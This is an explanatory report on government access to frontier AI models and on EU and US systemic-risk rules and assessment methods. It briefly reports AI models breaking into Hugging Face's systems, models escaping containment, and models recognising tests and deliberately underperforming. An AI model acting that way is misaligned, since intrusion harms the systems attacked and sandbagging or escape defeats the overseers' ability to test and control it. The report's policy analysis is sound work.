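# State access to frontier AI models and large computing facilities: systemic risk assessment, inspection and the power to veto

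## What states are asking for

State access to frontier AI means that a government, or experts working for it, can examine the most capable AI models and the data centres where companies train and run them. Governments want this access because such models may help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and because the companies that make the models hold most of the evidence on whether the models can do this. Governments seldom ask only to examine models and data centres. They also need some way to judge how dangerous a model is, and many want the legal power to keep a dangerous model off the market or to change the terms on which a company offers it.

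### Models, weights and training compute

The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do a wide range of distinct tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing images, and that other companies can build into their own products. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. A model at the frontier one year is ordinary a year or two later.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, describes how developers make such a model. They first collect and clean enormous quantities of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and each time it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds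 of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers. All that remains when training ends is the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that record the strength of the connections. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is written as a power of ten, so 10^26 operations is a one followed by 26 zeros. The measure appeals to lawmakers partly because outsiders can estimate it. When a company keeps the number secret, analysts estimate it from hardware specifications and usage patterns, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

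The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have covered models above 10^26 operations and that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more computing time to work on a question. It also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but that the bill would almost certainly have missed. It is also unclear whether to count the computation used for failed training runs and for producing artificial training data, both of which use a great deal. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover companies at the frontier, identified by something like their annual spending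 on AI research, and focus less on the properties of any one model.

### Developer, facility and service

Developers train frontier models in large AI facilities, which are data centres or groups of linked machines big enough to train such a model or serve it to a great many users. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, counts nearby buildings that run specialised AI chips as one data centre if they have the same owner or operator. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in November 2026 was in New Carlisle, Indiana, and could supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site, although Epoch AI lists it under the joint name of Amazon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Developers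 commonly use facilities owned by other companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both run mostly on capacity rented from cloud companies.

Most customers never receive the weights. The developer keeps them on machines it controls, and customers send requests over the internet through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's. A model offered this way is called a served model, and its customers have remote access. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025, of which 45 were released through an API. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download.

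A state can act on the developer, the facility or the service. The developer has the model's weights, the training data and the results of its own tests. It also has an address, officers and assets, so a regulator or court can make demands of it.

Large computing facilities are hard to hide. Epoch AI's researchers find them from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often infer a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. They estimate that their power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Photographs cannot show which model a site is running, and a single site may divide its chips among several customers.

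Whoever controls the service, meaning the traffic between customers and the model, can refuse a customer, add a filter or switch the model off. The US government acted on the service in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreign nationals. If a model's weights are published, there is no such traffic to control, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall weights after their release.

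The developer, the facility and the customer may also be in different countries. The fifth-largest site on Epoch AI's list is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, a country with no frontier developer. A government may therefore have authority over a computing facility but not over the company that uses it. A government with authority over neither can still regulate the hospitals and banks that buy the AI service.

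### Access, assessment and intervention

Public debate tends to treat government oversight of AI as a single demand, which people are for or against. It contains three separate questions.

"Access" can mean two things. Inspection access lets a regulator or its experts test or examine a model or a facility. Use access lets a state, or anyone else, use the model for its own purposes. The US government has sought both. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), it wants unfettered use of AI for warfare and other government purposes, and it is also arranging early access to new models for security review.

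Officials cannot assess a model just by looking at its weights. They need tests, people able to run them, and an agreed level of danger above which a result counts as alarming. The central idea in EU law is systemic risk, a risk specific to the most capable models that can spread at scale through the market or society.

A state may also have powers to act on what it finds. A veto is a legal power to prevent a model's release or a facility's operation. A suspension or recall takes a model that is already available out of use, temporarily or permanently. Direction, which is milder and probably more common, means that the state orders or presses a company to do something specific, such as adding a safeguard or limiting whom it serves.

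A state can hold the power of assessment, inspection or veto without the other two. Suppose a company in Norland trains a model called Heron in a data centre in Sudland and sells it to hospitals in Westland. Norland's inspectors may enter the company's offices and copy its test records, but they have no laboratory and no power to order anything. Sudland's energy minister can close the data centre by withdrawing its licence, but nobody in Sudland has examined Heron. Westland has the best AI laboratory of the three, but its scientists have only the access that paying customers have, and no law allows Westland to forbid the sale. Now suppose Heron can break into hospital software, and the proof is in files in Norland that the inspectors cannot interpret. Westland's scientists could interpret the files within hours but have no access to them, and Sudland's minister, who could stop Heron the same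 day, does not know there is a reason to.

Real governments divide the work in a similar way, sometimes within one country. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Any changes a company makes as a result are voluntary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the same department, runs export controls and can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence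 agency, decides which models are strong enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models" under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), set up in 2023, tests models under voluntary agreements. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* ranks it as the best-funded government agency that regularly does this.

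### Why developers know more than regulators

A developer knows what data it used, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues observe that companies keep much of this private. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets and making a model harder to steal or attack. Secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted material. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the model size, dataset size or training time for several of the most resource-intensive models, and that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

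In most sciences an outsider who doubts a result can repeat the experiment, but with frontier AI that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven things that AI developers have and their opponents in disputes lack, including the model, the data, the logs of what happened after release and the technical infrastructure needed to interpret them. A regulator who has to rely on a company's goodwill is not much better placed than those opponents. The logs are the main record of how people actually use a system, and a state that has asked only for the model will not have them.

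The gap is widest for models that a company uses internally and has not released. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. A power to demand information is of little use if officials do not know which company to ask or what to ask about.

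Access to developers' files would not answer every question, because developers themselves only partly understand their models. Researchers often cannot trace why a model produced a given output, and tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, on thin evidence, they may fix bad rules in place, and if they wait for good evidence, the harm may come first. Much of the case for inspection access rests on this dilemma, since inspection lets a state gather evidence sooner without yet committing to a decision.

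### A few firms in two countries

Cost also explains why so few companies develop frontier models. The cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and France, Canada, Britain and Hong Kong with one each. Companies alone made 87 of the year's 95 notable models, and OpenAI, Google and the Chinese firm Alibaba made 42 between them. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so these figures if anything understate how concentrated frontier development is. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

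The hardware is also concentrated among a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip.

Most governments are therefore trying to oversee models that foreign companies build, and often run, abroad. Britain is the clearest example, with a leading public testing institute but no major developer. In October 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that British scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long that would last, he said that anyone who depends on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister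 says*.

### From voluntary testing to binding powers

After the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments relied on companies to volunteer. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the US government in 2024, and renegotiated versions were still in force when Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Trump's order of 2 June kept the voluntary approach and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, but ten days later his administration used export controls against Anthropic. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act on model developers began on 2 August, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking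 powers* that the White House had completed its own framework, which was still voluntary. Some in Congress want to go further. In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to give the NSA access before release and would generally make release depend on following its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, according to a figure cited in Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. But Trump opposes binding regulation, and Wiblin expects it would be hard to find the 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto.

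## What counts as a systemic risk

A law that gives a government binding power over AI models has to define which models it covers. EU law does this with "systemic risk", a term from banking regulation that lawmakers redefined for AI. American lawmakers prefer "catastrophic risk", which they measure in deaths and financial damage. A model can meet one definition but not the other, and some dangerous models meet neither.

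### The definition in Article 3(65)

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) identifies three possible readings of "specific".

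Under the strictest reading, a risk is systemic only if the most advanced models alone pose it. Almost no risk would qualify, since older models can also help with hacking or disinformation. Under the loosest reading, the risk need only come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if lesser models have it too. Ordinary text generation would then qualify, so discrimination or false statements on a large scale could be systemic risks. The third reading compares levels of risk. If an old chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent only slightly and a new one could help a great deal, the difference would make the risk systemic. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the loosest reading but conclude that the third is the law, partly because the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as particular to the most advanced models.

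Oddly, this means that a severe risk is not systemic if it is about equally severe in old and new models. A model can also lose its systemic-risk status when better models appear, even if it has not become any safer.

The risk must also have a "significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU passed the AI Act under its power to harmonise the internal market, so a court could read "market" to mean commercial interests. On that reading, the risk from a model that treated an ethnic group with contempt might not count if it harmed no business. Hacker and colleagues argue for a broader reading in which fundamental rights are part of the market that EU law creates, though they admit the wording is inconclusive. The Digital Services Act,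 the EU's law on online platforms, has the same legal basis but does not require a significant impact on the market.

Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it to their customers. If 500 products use a model, a flaw in that model can appear in all of them.

Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act has turned systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. In practice, much of the category's content comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Code lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on the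 list, but a company can still identify it as a systemic risk.

### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if technical evaluation finds that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

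The developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that the model's specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk despite its high capabilities. The Commission then decides whether the developer has substantiated these arguments, according to EY (2025). Hacker and colleagues give the example of a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards. If the Commission designates a model, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give objective, detailed and new reasons, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date.

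The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts in place since June 2026. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, only one of which concerns compute. Others include benchmark results, reach, and the kinds of input and output a model handles.

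The protein-design model ESM3 shows how far this power extends. Anyone can download its smallest version, which has 1.4 billion weights. The largest has 98 billion and took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a tenth of the EU threshold. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call the judgement subjective and note that other researchers doubt whether current biological tools add much real-world risk. Annex XIII expressly mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, so its drafters evidently had such models in mind. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, which its guidelines usually identify by training compute above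 10^23 operations together with the ability to generate language. ESM3's inputs and outputs are proteins. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it at present. The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could still try to designate ESM3, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

### High-risk systems and catastrophic risk

The AI Act's "high-risk" category is separate from systemic risk. It classifies AI systems by their intended use, whereas systemic risk attaches to the underlying model, whatever anyone later builds with it. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a high-risk system must either serve one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice, or be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance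 In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a model with systemic risk to a jet engine that could go into many machines. A simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it contains no advanced model. The main duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

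US lawmakers have tried to quantify the harm. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill before Congress, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, uses the same two figures.

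The bill also requires the harm to come about in one of three ways. The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, it evades the control of its developer or user, or it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it. A fall in share prices is not property damage, and lawful activity of the federal government does not count.

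These definitions are easier to apply than the EU's, since officials can count deaths and estimate damage, but they are narrower. They exclude harm that accumulates in small amounts over years, because it never becomes a single incident. They would also exclude a model that distorted an election without killing anyone or damaging property, though EU law could treat this as harmful manipulation.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The bill combines a compute threshold with the kind of spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

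### Systemic risk in finance, and buffers for AI

In finance, systemic risk is a risk to a system of firms. A widely cited definition, by Kaufman and Scott, is the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". Economists who studied the bank runs of the 1930s found that the failure of one local bank could bring down others. Banks are linked because they lend to one another and often own the same assets, so each can look sound by itself while all are exposed to the same fall in house prices.

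The AI Act's definition starts with the abilities of a single model, which Hacker and colleagues regard as a mistake. They note that institutions using different models may still fail together if developers trained those models on similar data, as when many trading firms' systems all sell at once. This can happen even if none of the models is among the most advanced.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes borrowing from the rules that regulators wrote after the 2008 financial crisis. Some of those rules, such as capital requirements, strengthen individual banks. Others, called macro-prudential, address risk that builds up across the whole sector. One example is the counter-cyclical buffer, extra capital that banks must hold when lending is growing fast. Mehta argues that AI governance has developed only the first kind of rule. A jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards)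 that works on one company's AI agent may also work on similar agents at other companies before any of them has finished its own review. Several companies may also reach the same dangerous capability within a few months without anyone noticing the pattern, because each can see only its own results.

The proposal covers models that developers use internally. A government coordinator would collect reports from all the companies and look for patterns across them. Each model would also need a safety buffer, meaning more testing, independent audits, isolation from networks or slower deployment. The size of the buffer would depend partly on "effective compute-at-risk", which multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1. One factor is the model's autonomy and the other is its reach, or how many systems and users it can affect, both relative to the highest level in the sector.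 For example, a hypothetical model trained with 10^26 operations, with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.1, scores 5 × 10^24. An older model trained with only 3 × 10^25 operations, with the same autonomy and a reach of 1, scores 1.5 × 10^25. That is three times as much, so the older model would need the larger buffer, other things being equal.

Two other measures would adjust the buffer. One is the number of hours experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and for those with fuller access. The other is a score for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. When capabilities across the sector were rising quickly, the coordinator could raise everyone's requirements, as bank supervisors do in a credit boom.

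Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks fails in some respects. An auditor can check a bank's balance sheet, but there is no equivalent check for an AI model's capabilities. Investors do not reprice a developer's risk daily, and no central bank can step in after a failure. Companies would have an incentive to game the scores, as banks did with their own risk models until regulators limited how far those models could reduce a bank's capital requirement. The paper reports no experiments, and the autonomy and reach factors would be matters of judgement. These weaknesses mostly affect the buffers, though. A coordinator would not need to calculate any score to notice that one jailbreak works on three companies' models, which testing each model separately would not reveal.

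### Four hard cases

A small company could train a cheap model on the answers of a much larger one (distillation) and use far fewer than 10^25 operations. If the result matches the best general-purpose models, it has high-impact capabilities however little computation went into training it, and the developer loses only the benefit of being below the threshold. The harder case is a model that falls slightly short of the frontier in general ability but is very good at one dangerous thing. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, warns that general ability scores can miss such models. The Commission could designate one for having an equivalent impact, but it would first have to find out about it. The American bill has a higher threshold and would not apply.

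Suppose thousands of hospitals use one model to check drug doses, and an update makes it wrong everywhere on the same morning. A bank supervisor would recognise this as systemic risk, and it has reach, harms public health and spreads through the value chain. Yet it may not meet the EU definition, which requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, because an ordinary model in the same position would have done the same damage. The software in each hospital may well be a high-risk system and will have to satisfy the rules for medical devices, but those rules deal with one product at a time. The American definition would not cover the failure either, even if 60 patients died, because a mistaken dose is not weapons assistance or an escape from control, and is unlikely to count as murder.

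The EU rules fit open-weight models better. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press, reports an estimate by Austria's telecoms regulator that Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose weights anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) notes that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The developer of an open-weight model would also struggle to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by pointing to safeguards, since users can remove them.

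Whether systemic-risk rules cover a model that never leaves its developer became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, reports OpenAI's finding that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A company could argue that a model it never sells stays in that phase. But a model that does a company's daily work is arguably no longer a prototype, and Andrš warns companies not to assume that internal models are out of scope. Mehta thinks that purely internal tools remain largely outside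 any formal regime. The American bill is clearer because its definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's own use of a model.

The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models broke out of containment, including whether these affected the EU, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The effect on the EU matters legally because a systemic risk must affect the Union market.

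### Compute as a proxy for risk

Compute is attractive as a threshold mainly because a company can calculate it before training has finished, when there is no model yet to test. It also does not depend on a model's behaviour. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly in it, which makes a threshold based on test scores alone unreliable.

But compute measures only the effort put into a model. Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from fewer operations, and Hacker and colleagues add that a small model embedded in critical infrastructure can do more damage than a huge one that few people use. Regulators also rely on the companies' own figures, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Vanschoren instead proposes combining tests of ability with tests of harmful behaviour, and reserving the most expensive tests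 for models that are very capable or intended for high-risk fields. However, tests of harmful behaviour are still immature.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page describes the Act's threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to spare local companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio support a revision along with a way for developers to rebut the classification. In February 2026 an internal Commission note made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities and moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026),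 in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, though tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. The legal text of 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still sets the threshold at 10^25 and requires the Commission to amend it when necessary.

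Much of the disagreement arises because the threshold is used both to measure danger and to decide which developers must examine their models closely. It measures danger poorly, but it can still be useful for the second purpose. A harmless model above the line means some testing and paperwork for its developer, while a dangerous one below it may get no serious examination at all. That favours a low threshold with an easy rebuttal over a high one. A rise to 10^26, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites as a recommendation, would take Llama 3 405B out of the presumption. The Commission would then have to identify more of the dangerous models through individual designation, using criteria that it has put off developing.

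## How a systemic risk assessment is carried out

In the EU and in California, the company that builds a model also assesses its risks, and officials see the result. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk (a large-scale danger specific to the most capable models) to test the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce the risk. The Act does not prescribe a method. The most detailed official method is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted.

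### What signing the Code means in law

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken Article 55.

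The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Article 55 applies whether or not a company signs, so non-signatories have to design their own way of complying and persuade the AI Office that it is adequate.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the earlier wording, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Commission could approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and give it "general validity within the Union". The amended *Article 56* no longer contains that power. The Commission now judges whether a code covers the Act's duties, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states.

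The Commission cannot turn the present Code into general law by approving it. It can still write common rules for all developers if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, but the Commission and the Board have already confirmed that the Code is adequate and would have to reverse that decision. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

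### From a list of risks to a decision

A signatory first writes a framework, a standing document on how it will assess and limit the risks of all its models. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the framework at least once a year. While developing a model, it runs quick, often automated tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute. At a minimum, it must carry out a full assessment before it puts the model on the market.

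The company begins the full assessment by listing risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk, it asks how fast the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and what about the model might cause it. The cause might be an ability such as long-range planning, a tendency such as deceiving users, or a circumstance such as access to other software.

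Whatever this search finds, the company must add the four risks that the Code specifies. The first is that the model makes a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident significantly easier to bring about or significantly more damaging. The second, cyber offence, is that the model does the same for large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems. The third, harmful manipulation, is the strategic distortion of what large populations, or people who make high-stakes decisions, believe or do. The fourth, loss of control, is that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

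For each risk on the list, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. It then gathers evidence that does not depend on its own model, for example by reading research, studying past incidents, interviewing experts and checking what rival models can already do. The comparison with rivals matters because a new model adds less danger if a free one already gives criminals the same help.

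Next the company tests the model. The Code's examples include question sets, simulations, attempts to break the safeguards, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. Testers must also try to draw out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. A model that fails a task because of a poor prompt will look safer than it is. The Code requires testers to be at least as good at elicitation as the attackers in the scenario, and to guard against a model that deliberately does badly. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

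The company must also bring in outside evaluators unless it has searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, or unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier "safe reference model". The second exception is generous, because a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if it never went through the Code's process, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

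Once it has the test results, the company models each risk by tracing the steps from the model's abilities to the harm. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. Under the Code, it can express these estimates as a percentage range and a sum in euros, or as a single word such as "moderate".

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable by using tiers, which are measurable levels of danger defined mainly by what a model can do. A tier might begin, for example, when a model can break into a simulated company network without help. At least one tier must be above the model's present level. The company also adds a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something, the model may improve after the assessment, and users may defeat the safeguards. The Code does not set the size of the margin or the acceptable level of risk, so the company has to choose and justify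 both.

If the risk is acceptable, the company may go ahead. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment. The company should give the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release that explains the decision and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one at once. It must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

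The assessment continues after release, when the company collects complaints, watches for misuse and gives outside researchers access to the model. It must report serious incidents within deadlines that range from two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The company may also have to carry out a new assessment if an incident undermines its reasons for thinking the model safe.

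### A worked example with invented numbers

The developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the first section that can break into hospital software, wants to know how likely one particular criminal group is to use it to disable a hospital within a year. Analysts divide the attack into five steps and give each a low and a high estimate of its probability, assuming the previous step has succeeded. All the numbers are invented.

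| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| The group decides to attack a hospital with Heron | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| It gets past Heron's safeguards | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Heron finds a way into the hospital's network | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| The attackers reach clinical systems before anyone notices | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The hospital cannot restore those systems within a week | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **All five steps** | **0.00006** | **0.0756** |

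The probability of the whole attack is the product of the probabilities of its five steps. It is 0.006% with the low estimates and about 7.6% with the high ones. The high result is 1,260 times the low one, although no single step's high estimate is more than six times its low estimate. If the damage could be anything from €20 million to €500 million, the expected loss is between €1,200 and €37.8 million.

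These extremes assume that the analysts were wrong in the same direction at every step. If their errors are independent, many cancel out. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is the best guess, and the errors follow a bell curve on that scale. The combined range is then about 0.04% to 1.1%, which is still a 26-fold spread. But the errors may well not be independent, because analysts who underrate Heron's skill at one step will probably underrate it at others.

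The steps can also depend on each other. Suppose attackers get into a typical network 30% of the time and move through it unnoticed 30% of the time. Multiplying gives a 9% chance of doing both. But attackers who are good enough to get in are probably also better at hiding. If those who get in go unnoticed 80% of the time, the chance is 24%.

The number of attackers matters even more. If 100 such groups act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.6% on the low estimate and more than 99.9% on the high one.

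Suppose the developer has promised to release Heron only if the probability for one group is below 1% a year. The low estimate is well below that limit and the high one is above it, so the decision depends on the safety margin. A cautious developer would use the high estimate and improve the safeguards before release. If the improvement cut the chance of getting past them to between 0.01 and 0.05, the high estimate for the whole attack would fall to 0.63%, and Heron would meet the limit. The decision would then depend almost entirely on the claim about safeguards, so an outside examiner should test that claim hardest.

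### Why methods from nuclear power do not transfer

Engineers first used this kind of arithmetic on a large scale in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The study started from an event such as a loss of coolant, traced what would follow if each safety system worked or failed, and multiplied the probabilities along each branch. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed whether AI developers could do the same.

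The main obstacle is that developers cannot list most of the ways a general-purpose AI model might fail, whereas a reactor's designers can do this for a reactor. The model works in open-ended settings, its errors can look like correct answers, and nobody can fully follow its reasoning. Adversaries also change their methods, and each new model changes what they can do. Jackson and colleagues add that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without saying what that is. The Code's glossary does define the phrase, as the forefront of research that goes beyond best practice, but it names no method, and experts have not agreed on one.

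One proposal is to build scenarios and estimate the probability of each step, as in the Heron example. Another is to use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends explicitly on the events that lead to it. Such a network would deal with the problem of the skilled attacker, and analysts could update it when new test results arrived. But it needs many more probabilities, and most would have to come from experts, who find it hard to estimate them accurately. The workshop listed open questions but did not try to answer them. For now, the probabilities in risk reports are mostly organised expert opinion, even when they look precise.

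### How well developers do it

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%.

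The weaknesses relate directly to the Code's steps. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified risks. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. None had a limit comparable to the 1% in the Heron example. On big decisions such as pausing development, most wrote that they "may consider" acting. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow.

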